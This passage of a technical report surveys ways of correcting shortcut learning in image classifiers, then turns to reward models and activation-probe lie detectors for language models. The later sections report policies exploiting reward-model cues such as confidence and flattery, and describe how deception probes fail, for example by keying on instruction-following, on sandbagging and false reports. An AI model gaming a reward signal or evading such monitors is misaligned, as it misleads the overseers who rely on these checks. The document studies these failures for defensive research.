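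The main assumption is that everything else the network needs lies at right angles to v. Suppose instead that the core feature points in the direction (0.6, 0.8). Two birds that lie 5 units apart along this direction differ by (3, 4) before the projection and by (3, 0) after it. The projection shrinks the distance between them from 5 to 3, removing 40% of the difference in the core feature along with the cue. The projection also applies to every class, although a cue for one class may be a core feature for another.

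A related version, A-ClArC, takes z from examples that do contain the cue, so every input appears to have it. The network then has to be fine-tuned, because it would otherwise assign nearly every input to the class associated with the cue.

Concept erasure follows the same idea but calculates the smallest change that removes every linear trace of the cue. When the cue's value g is known for each example, the formula in *LEACE* (2023) reduces, for a single cue, to

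a′ = a − [Cov(a, g) / Var(g)] × (g − mean of g).

After the erasure, the covariance between the activations and the cue is zero. *LEACE* also derives a version that needs cue labels only during fitting, not when the classifier is in use. According to *MidSteer* (2026), removing a concept by steering along one direction is a special case of this erasure, in which the activations have a mean of zero, a variance of one and no correlation with one another.

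Erasure can do great damage when the cue and the core feature usually occur together in the data. Suppose each of the 1,000 bird photographs has activations a = (b, g), where b is 1 for a waterbird's body and −1 for a landbird's, and g is 1 for a water background and −1 for land. Body and background agree in 98% of the photographs, so Cov(a, g) = (0.96, 1), and the formula subtracts (0.96, 1) × g from a.

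| Group | Images | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds over water | 490 | (1, 1) | (0.04, 0) |
| Waterbirds over land | 10 | (1, −1) | (1.96, 0) |
| Landbirds over water | 10 | (−1, 1) | (−1.96, 0) |
| Landbirds over land | 490 | (−1, −1) | (−0.04, 0) |

In the two large groups, the difference between waterbird and landbird bodies has fallen from 2 to 0.08, so a little noise would make them indistinguishable. A nonlinear classifier could still recover the background perfectly, because a first number of 1.96 or −0.04 always means land. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives the same warning about nonlinear predictors and describes SPLINCE, a variant of erasure that preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label.

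A simple precaution is to estimate the cue's direction within a single class. Among waterbirds alone, b is constant, so the covariance points along (0, 1) and the projection leaves the body feature unchanged. Delzer and Bender recommend this for concept vectors in general. However, the estimate then depends on the few examples in that class's minority group.

### Penalizing explanations

An engineer can also fine-tune the network with a loss that discourages reliance on the cue. In 2017, Ross and colleagues introduced a penalty on high attribution scores in parts of the input that a person has marked as irrelevant, such as the corner with the source tag. This suits cues that have a location. For other cues, Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) uses a concept vector in place of a marked region and minimizes

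classification loss + λ × [(gradient of the output with respect to a) · v]².

The term in brackets is the sensitivity score from concept-vector tests. For model D, the gradient of b + 2g is (1, 2) and the cue's direction is (0, 1), so the penalty is 4λ. Reducing the weight on the background from 2 to 0.5 lowers the penalty to 0.25λ. Unlike projection, the penalty can apply to only some classes.

Anders and colleagues object that a good explanation doesn't guarantee a good model, because researchers have manipulated networks into producing arbitrary attribution maps without changing their predictions. The gradient penalty may not guarantee a good model either, because a gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change. A network could be insensitive to slightly more water and still respond to the difference between a lake and a forest, so an engineer should confirm the correction with counterfactual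 edits.

### Removing features that a person recognizes

Concept vectors require examples labeled with the cue. A sparse autoencoder provides candidate features without such labels by rewriting each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … ,

where the d's are fixed directions and most of the f's are zero for any one input. A person examines the inputs that activate a feature, decides whether it is relevant to the task, and ablates it if not, by setting its f to zero.

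Marks and colleagues tried this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) on a classifier that read short biographies and named the person's profession. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender and profession predicted the label equally well, and the classifier relied heavily on gender. The researchers ablated the features they judged to be about gender, and their judgment supplied the outside information. The classifier then recognized professions much more accurately in biographies where gender and profession no longer went together. The method depends on the autoencoder having separate features for the cue and the task.

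Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, apply a similar decomposition to the pictures themselves. Their method, DictXAI, describes each picture as a sum of small visual elements plus a remainder, then attributes the model's output to the elements. A practitioner can subtract the elements that make up the cue from the training pictures and train a new model on the result. Cleaning the pictures, unlike correcting one network, also protects any later model trained on them.

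They tested this on handwritten digits by adding a watermark to every training picture of a 6. The watermark was a horizontal stripe, a dotted line in varying positions, or a signature in the corner. The dictionary had 800 elements, learned from the contaminated pictures. In the test set, the watermark was equally common on all digits. After cleaning and retraining, accuracy came within 0.7 percentage points of a model trained on clean digits for the stripe, 0.0 for the dotted line and 0.2 for the signature. This required removing 2.8%, 5.8% and 1.0% of the elements, respectively. Removing the most relevant pixels instead worked best when 7.5%, 9.6% and 5.7% of the pixels were removed, and it left sharp edges and grey patches in the pictures.

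These figures are favourable to the method. A mask showed exactly where the watermark was, as a stand-in for human inspection, and the removal budget was the one that performed best on the test set. The watermarks were also simple shapes drawn over a digit. A cue such as a person's sex, which affects many parts of a face, would be much harder to subtract.

### Learning from false counterfactuals

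Counterfactual knowledge distillation adds the missing examples and uses the model's own errors to find them. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe the procedure:

1. An image generator alters each training picture until the model changes its answer.
2. A teacher who knows the task compares the two pictures and decides whether the correct label has changed as well.
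3. If it hasn't, the counterfactual is false, and it joins the training data with the original label.
4. The engineer retrains the model on the enlarged dataset and repeats the steps if necessary.

Suppose a model relies on the background. The generator can change the model's answer from "waterbird" to "landbird" by replacing the lake with a forest. The teacher still labels the bird a waterbird, so the picture becomes a new example of a waterbird over land. If the generator changes the bird instead, the counterfactual is true and the procedure discards it.

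The method does not require anyone to name or label the cue, and it can work even when the minority groups contain no examples. It assumes that the generator can change the cue realistically and that the teacher can evaluate the result. The teacher may be a person who knows the subject but not data science, a second model trained on unbiased data, or a program that checks which regions have changed. The method takes much more work when there are many classes, because each pair of classes needs its own counterfactuals.

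### The corrections side by side

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared five of these corrections on five image datasets under difficult conditions, with little data and a very strong association between label and cue. In Squares, an artificial dataset, the label is the brightness of a small square and the cue is the brightness of the background. Two tasks use CelebA: recognizing smiles, with the opacity of an added watermark as the cue, and recognizing blond hair, with sex as the cue. In Camelyon17, the task is to find cancer in tissue samples, and the cue is the colour tint typical of each of two hospitals. In Follicles, the task is to tell growing ovarian follicles from dormant ones, and the cue is their size.

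Each of the first four datasets had two variants of 1,000 images each, 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the symmetric variant, 98% of each class had the cue value typical of that class. In the asymmetric variant, one class had this 98-to-2 split and the other was evenly divided. Each minority group therefore had eight training images and two validation images. Follicles, the ninth variant, kept its natural association and all of its 1,507 images.

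Delzer and Bender trained one ResNet-18 per variant from scratch and applied every correction to that same network. They used group DRO, which minimizes the largest group loss, to fine-tune the biased network instead of training a new one. The table gives average group accuracy on test images, in percent. Methods that need group labels were given correct ones. The last row is the mean of the nine results above it.

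| Variant | Uncorrected | Distillation | Gradient penalty | Projection | Group DRO | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | **94.5** | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | **92.4** | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | **79.6** | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | **86.6** | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
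| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | **79.1** | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | **87.2** | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | **81.3** | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | **81.8** |
| Follicles | 72.5 | **83.9** | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

One of the explanation-based methods (projection, the gradient penalty or distillation) performed best on eight of the nine variants, and distillation was best on six. Only distillation helped substantially on the task with the most complex cue, the person's sex in the blond-hair pictures.

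Results for worst-group accuracy are similar but less one-sided, with explanation-based methods scoring highest on seven variants. On the symmetric Squares, distillation raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 88.3%, while retraining the last layer reached only 4.8%. On the asymmetric Camelyon17, distillation lowered it from 42.1% to 36.2%, while group DRO raised it to 75.6%. Delzer and Bender examined the generated tissue images for the cause but could not identify a fault, because judging such images takes a pathologist's knowledge. An engineer would face the same difficulty with any specialized data.

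The test put last-layer retraining at an unusual disadvantage. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender retrained the layer on images the network had already seen, 32 of them in each of the eight small variants. In most cases the network already classified these images perfectly, so the loss was close to zero and the weights barely changed. On Follicles, which had 93 images per group, the network had classified only 81.6% of the images correctly. Retraining improved average group accuracy there by ten points and ranked second among the methods. Group DRO also started from a network with very low training losses, which probably made it less effective.

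Unlike the other methods, distillation had an oracle as its teacher, a model trained on data in which all groups were equally large. The oracle evaluated four counterfactuals for each training and validation image, or about 4,000 per small variant. A human expert could in principle do this, but slowly and with some mistakes. The other methods received a cue label for every image, which distillation did not use, so the methods differed in their outside information as well as their algorithms. Delzer and Bender helped develop distillation, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

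Differences of one or two points in the table mean little, because each variant had only one biased network. The larger differences are convincing evidence that new minority examples help when there are only eight to begin with. They don't show that distillation would do best with hundreds of minority examples, where last-layer retraining and group DRO have done well. Earlier benchmark studies, which did not include distillation or the gradient penalty, had mixed results, and in some of them ERM matched the best remedies. Ravuru and Srivastava, who built UNMASK, likewise found no remedy that did best on both of their tasks.

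The methods also differed in how much computation they needed. Projection took a few seconds to find the concept vector, then at most 25 passes through the data. The gradient penalty sometimes needed over 200 passes, and group DRO needed several hundred or more. Distillation needed the most computation, mainly because of the image generation.

### When the group labels are unreliable

Every method in the comparison except distillation needs group labels, which engineers seldom have. Delzer and Bender therefore tried to obtain them with spectral relevance analysis, which clusters attribution maps. They got usable labels for only five of the nine variants. The analysis failed for the asymmetric smiling variant, the symmetric Camelyon17 variant and both blond-hair variants.

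The clusters sometimes followed another pattern in the data. Some tissue images, by chance all from one class, had a black bar across them, and the analysis grouped images by the bar instead of the colour tint. The blond-hair pictures clustered by background colour. Clustering algorithms almost never produced usable labels, so the researchers had to draw the clusters by hand, with the advantage of knowing which cue to look for.

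Even the usable estimated labels were often wrong for the minority groups, where accuracy mattered most. In the symmetric smiling variant, only 20% of the images assigned to one minority group belonged there; for the other, the figure was 58%. Using these labels instead of the correct ones lowered the gradient penalty's average group accuracy from 68.7% to 57.0%. On Follicles, it fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's accuracy. Projection was less sensitive to label errors, and on Follicles it did slightly better with the estimated labels (78.3%) than with the correct ones (76.6%).

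An improvement from worse labels suggests that chance played a part, likely because the validation split is so small. With two images in a minority group, the group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one of those images changes average group accuracy by 12.5 points. In the symmetric variants, a network that guesses on minority images gets all four right one time in 16. An engineer who tries 100 settings could therefore expect about six to look perfect on those groups by luck.

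This affected the gradient penalty most because it has many settings, including a penalty strength that Delzer and Bender varied from 0.1 to ten million. In the smiling variant with estimated labels, one of the top 20 candidates by validation score was about as good as the best model found with correct labels, but it ranked twelfth. Projection had the same problem. On Follicles, a different kind of concept vector at the same layer would have given 81.1% instead of 76.6%. Last-layer retraining has few settings, which limits the damage from a poor validation split.

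### Choosing a model without group labels

Methods that train without group labels often still use them to choose the final model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports doing this in its own comparison, selecting the final version of every method by worst-group accuracy.

One alternative is worst-class accuracy, the accuracy in the class where the model does worst, which needs only ordinary labels. Zheng and colleagues used it to select models for ShortcutProbe, which finds candidate shortcuts in the activations. To correct the network, they retrain its last layer to minimize

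λ × (loss on held-out examples) / (loss when the layer sees only the shortcut component).

The layer therefore has to classify the examples well and the shortcut component badly. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. Both last-layer retraining and automatic feature reweighting worked without group labels here.

| Dataset | ERM | Training twice | Last layer, class labels only | Automatic feature reweighting | ShortcutProbe |
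|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.3 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 88.7 | 90.8 |
| CelebA | 45.6 | 40.6 | 72.2 | 77.8 | 83.4 |
| CheXpert | 22.0 | 60.4 | 72.7 | 72.4 | 75.0 |
| MultiNLI | 67.0 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 66.6 | 74.3 |
| CivilComments | 58.5 | 68.3 | 76.6 | 74.6 | 79.9 |

ShortcutProbe did best on all five datasets, though only by half a point on Waterbirds. Its held-out images for Waterbirds came from the balanced validation split, which explains why the simpler methods also did so well. On CheXpert, where the groups combine race and sex with the diagnosis, accuracy in the worst group rose, but average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 79.0%. Zheng and colleagues found that retraining still helped somewhat when they replaced the detected shortcuts with random directions, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on finding the right shortcut.

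Selecting by worst-class accuracy can lead to the wrong model when the validation data are as skewed as the training data. In the set of 1,000 bird photographs, the background-only model scores 98% in each class and the realistic model of the bird's body scores 97%, so the shortcut model ranks higher on both worst-class and overall accuracy. Worst-class accuracy is more informative when minority examples make up a large share of one class, or when the validation split is already balanced, as on Waterbirds.

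Distillation offers a different criterion, feedback accuracy:

(counterfactuals the teacher accepts as true) / (all counterfactuals generated from the validation images).

If a model relies on the background, most of its counterfactuals will change the scenery and leave the bird unchanged, and the teacher will reject them. As the model comes to rely on the bird, the share of accepted counterfactuals (the feedback accuracy) rises towards 1. This measure works even if the validation split contains no minority examples, but it covers only the changes that the generator can make. If the generator cannot alter a cue convincingly, the teacher may never see that shortcut, and feedback accuracy can be high while the model still relies on the cue.

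## Reward models and activation probes for language models

Developers also use classifiers to train and monitor language models. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training. An activation probe checks a model's internal activations for signs of behavior such as lying. Both can learn shortcuts from their training examples.

### A classifier for pairs of answers

To train a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same question and record which one they choose. The model gives each answer a score r, and training minimizes

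−log σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

Here σ turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person would choose the first answer. With scores of 2 and 1, that probability is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first answer and 1.31 if they chose the second.

A reward model is a classifier with two classes. It takes a question and a pair of answers as input, and its label is the answer a person chose. It is trained with the usual classification loss, with the difference between the answers' scores as the margin. Anything the two answers share cancels out in that difference, so the model can only use cues that differ between them, such as length.

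It is harder to decide whether a reward model should use a cue like list formatting than whether a bird classifier should use the background of a photograph. If people like lists, that preference is part of what the reward model is supposed to learn.

### Length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested reliance on five cues: length, structure (such as formatting as a list), jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each cue, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each to contain more of the cue, then rewrite that version to contain less. They compared the two rewrites with each other so that side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

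The researchers tested four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data, and then fine-tuned them on 500 to 1,000 additional pairs per cue. The table shows how often models and people chose the version with more of the cue. It also shows how fine-tuning changed the models' rate and their disagreement with the majority, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

| Cue | Models | People | Change in models' rate | Change in disagreement |
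|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Flattery | slightly below people | about 50% | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Averaged over the five cues, the gap between the models' rate and people's rate fell from 20.5 points to 10.0, and disagreement on individual pairs fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on a general benchmark for reward models hardly changed. But the intervals show a clear drop in disagreement only for jargon and vagueness.

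To make the additional pairs, the researchers chose pairs in which neither answer contained the cue and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. Because the cue was always in the rejected answer, these pairs went beyond balancing the data and taught the model to penalize the cue rather than ignore it. This may be why disagreement rose slightly for structure and flattery, where the models had not favored the cue more than people did.

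Flattery was a greater problem when general language models acted as judges. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time.

The human verdicts are uncertain. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people flipping coins would average 75% on this measure. Agreement was 71.9% on length and 74.1% on flattery, although votes for a tie may have lowered these figures. A reward model cannot reliably match the majority on individual pairs when that majority is close to random, so the overall rates are more informative for these two cues. Agreement on vagueness was 85.7%, but the raters were three of the researchers.

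### How much of the reliance the data explain

The training data did contain some of these associations. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, people chose the structured answer in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one contained jargon. Ravuru and Srivastava also found length and format associations in preference data, but had no reward model to test for reliance on them.

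Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models exaggerate such associations. On average, the amount of the cue correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices on the rewritten pairs and at −0.12 with people's choices. But turning probabilities into choices amplifies a skew here too. If two answers differ only in structure, a model that has learned the 65.5% exactly will choose the structured one every time. The observed 89.5% therefore does not prove exaggeration.

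The models chose jargon 47.5% of the time, less often than the people who labeled the training data, who chose it 54.4% of the time. The larger gap is between those labelers and the people who rated the rewritten pairs, who chose jargon only 20.9% of the time. Jargon may have accompanied real expertise in the training answers, whereas the rewriting was meant to keep the content constant. The two groups may also have had different tastes. In either case, much of what looks like a fault in the models could have come from the data.

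Fine-tuning on new data can change the reliance, but this doesn't show that the old data caused it. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of the starting model in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* by training reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. They then scored every word in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Compared with the Gemma version, the Llama version ranked words about individual achievement higher and words about relationships lower.

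With 77,000 preference pairs, this gap narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. Offsetting it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and even that was not enough when one of the models started from Qwen, a third base model. Both models trained on the same preference data, so the data cannot explain the difference between them. For someone training a reward model, the base model is part of the learning procedure, although its own biases presumably come from its pretraining text.

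This experiment concerns values rather than length or format. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models rank answers from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. This effect is closer to a style cue, and the source of the preference data does not explain it.

Attempts to remove a length bias can reverse it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school mathematics problems, each with a correct answer and a wrong one. The correct answers averaged 171 words, or 477 after padding. An older model picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove a bias toward long answers, picked it less often. Projecting a length direction out of the activations reduced both biases without lowering accuracy on the unpadded answers. This method worked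 poorly for flattery, which a single direction did not capture well.

### When a language model trains against the score

An image classifier's shortcut does not change the photographs people give it. A reward model's shortcut does change its inputs, because developers use the scores to train a language model, called the policy, and the policy writes the answers that the reward model scores next. Training usually also penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point. The ideal result under that penalty is

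p(answer) ∝ p₀(answer) × e^(r(answer)/β),

where p₀ is the probability before training and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.02, a cue that adds just 0.1 to the score makes an answer about 150 times as likely relative to an otherwise equal one. Actual training stops well short of this ideal, but a reliance too small to matter on a test set can still have a large effect on the policy.

Removing one cue may increase the use of another, as balancing the backgrounds did in UrbanCars. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Llama model against a reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token (a word or part of one). With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. The Llama model's stated confidence also rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy fell from 56% to 41% on open-ended factual questions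 and stayed the same on multiple-choice questions. Training without the penalty left confidence and open-ended accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as the policy exploiting confidence instead of length. That fits Fein and colleagues' finding that reward models give lower scores to hedged answers, even correct ones. However, a strong length penalty could also reduce accuracy directly by cutting useful content, and the rise in confidence is small.

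More generally, they prove that no measurement on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the policy to another cue or makes its answers worse, because the outcome also depends on the policy's starting point. Developers therefore have to train a policy, or at least select among its answers by score, and check what else has changed. They surveyed 30 published corrections, and none had enough reported measurements to show that it worked.

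### What an activation probe learns from a few examples

Earlier in this report, probes were a way to test what a network encodes. Here the probe is itself the classifier, and the question is which property it relies on. To build a lie detector, for example, a developer collects honest and dishonest answers from a language model, records the model's activations, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of answer apart.

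Examples of real misbehaviour may be scarce, and a small training set makes accidental cues more likely. Suppose there are three lies and three honest answers, and each of 1,000 irrelevant properties occurs independently in half of all answers. Each property has a 1 in 32 chance of separating the lies from the honest answers perfectly, so on average about 31 will. With three lies and 100 honest answers, almost certainly none will.

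Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found that additional negative examples help. With one to ten positive examples, using hundreds or thousands of negatives instead of an equal number raised the average AUC by 0.045 for detecting spam and 0.055 for detecting dishonesty. Doubling the positives with text from a language model helped about as much as doubling them with real examples. Using generated text to multiply the positives by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, probably because the probes learned its style.

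Adding negative examples does not remove a shortcut if all the positive examples share a cue that the negatives lack. For example, if every lie in the training set comes from a role-play and no honest answer does, a probe can learn to detect role-play instead of lying, even if the developer adds many more honest answers from outside role-plays.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found a cue of this kind: whether an answer follows instructions. In ordinary training data, a truthful answer usually also follows the prompt. One test separates the two. For example, it asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets and offers "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. Another test tells the model to play a character such as a flat-earther, then presents true and false answers under that instruction. The table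 gives the AUC for five probes on Llama 3.3 70B. An AUC near zero means a probe ranks almost every false answer as more truthful than the true ones.

| Training examples | Character test | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|
| Role-plays with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers followed by the question "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.901 | 0.032 |
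| True and false statements | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false statements, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probe with the worst score on obedience had the largest training set, almost 130,000 replies, so the number of examples was not the problem. The last two probes use the same type of classifier and similar statements. Adding questions where obedience requires a false answer removed the reliance on obedience, which is good evidence that the reliance came from the data. The researchers designed those questions to break this association, so the improvement on the character test is more informative than the perfect score on obedience. Other cues probably remain, since on Gemma 4 the "Did you lie?" probe passed the obedience test and two similar ones but scored 0.171 on the character test.

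### Whitening the activations

The learning procedure can also favour a cue, because a linear probe with a penalty on large weights favours directions in which the activations vary widely. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show this by writing the penalty as

v₁²/λ₁ + v₂²/λ₂ + … ,

where λ₁ is the variance of the activations along the first direction and v₁ is how much the probe's score changes per standard deviation along it. If a cue has a variance of 25 and the core feature a variance of 1, the same influence on the score costs 25 times less through the cue.

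Whitening rotates and rescales the activations so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. The penalty becomes v₁² + v₂² + …, which no longer favours the cue. For a linear probe on centred data, this penalty is equivalent to the λ·f² penalty that Puli and colleagues used to control margins. Whitening doesn't require cue labels or a guess about what the cue might be.

Their theory also shows that whitening removes the learning procedure's preference for large features but leaves whatever reliance on the cue the data favour. In an artificial task, the cue is five times as large as the core feature and matches the label 90% of the time. When both features vary little within each class (a standard deviation of 0.1 before the cue is enlarged), the formula gives the core feature an influence of 0.97 on the score and the cue 0.02. When both vary ten times as much, the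 influences are 0.40 and 0.24, because the core feature is then unreliable enough for the cue to add information.

Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on probes trained on last-layer activations from a ResNet-50 for images or BERT for text. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over unprocessed activations and by 23.6 points over rescaling each activation. It also helped significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI, perhaps because negation is not a high-variance feature. When they combined whitening with retraining on reweighted or balanced data, it helped further on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on the other two datasets.

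None of these tests involved a chat model or a lie detector, and *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) gives reason to doubt that variance identifies the cues in deception probes. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on role-played deception and applied it to other kinds. Its AUC was 0.706 for false reports about insider trading and 0.606 for deliberate underperformance. Restricting the probe to about 15 well-chosen directions raised both figures by more than 0.2, but a direction's variance did not predict whether it would be useful. Choosing those directions required labeled examples of the new kinds of deception. When a language model chose directions from their descriptions instead, the AUC rose to 0.881 for the reports but only 0.662 for underperformance.

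Whitening is also harder with a small training set, because it requires an estimate of how all the activations vary together. When there are about as many activations as examples, whitening with a naive estimate greatly enlarges some directions that contain only noise, which the probe can then use to memorize its training examples. Holstege and colleagues reduce this problem with a corrected estimate of the variances. Since whitening requires no labels, a developer with only a few examples of lies could also estimate the variances from a large amount of ordinary text, though Holstege and colleagues did not test this.
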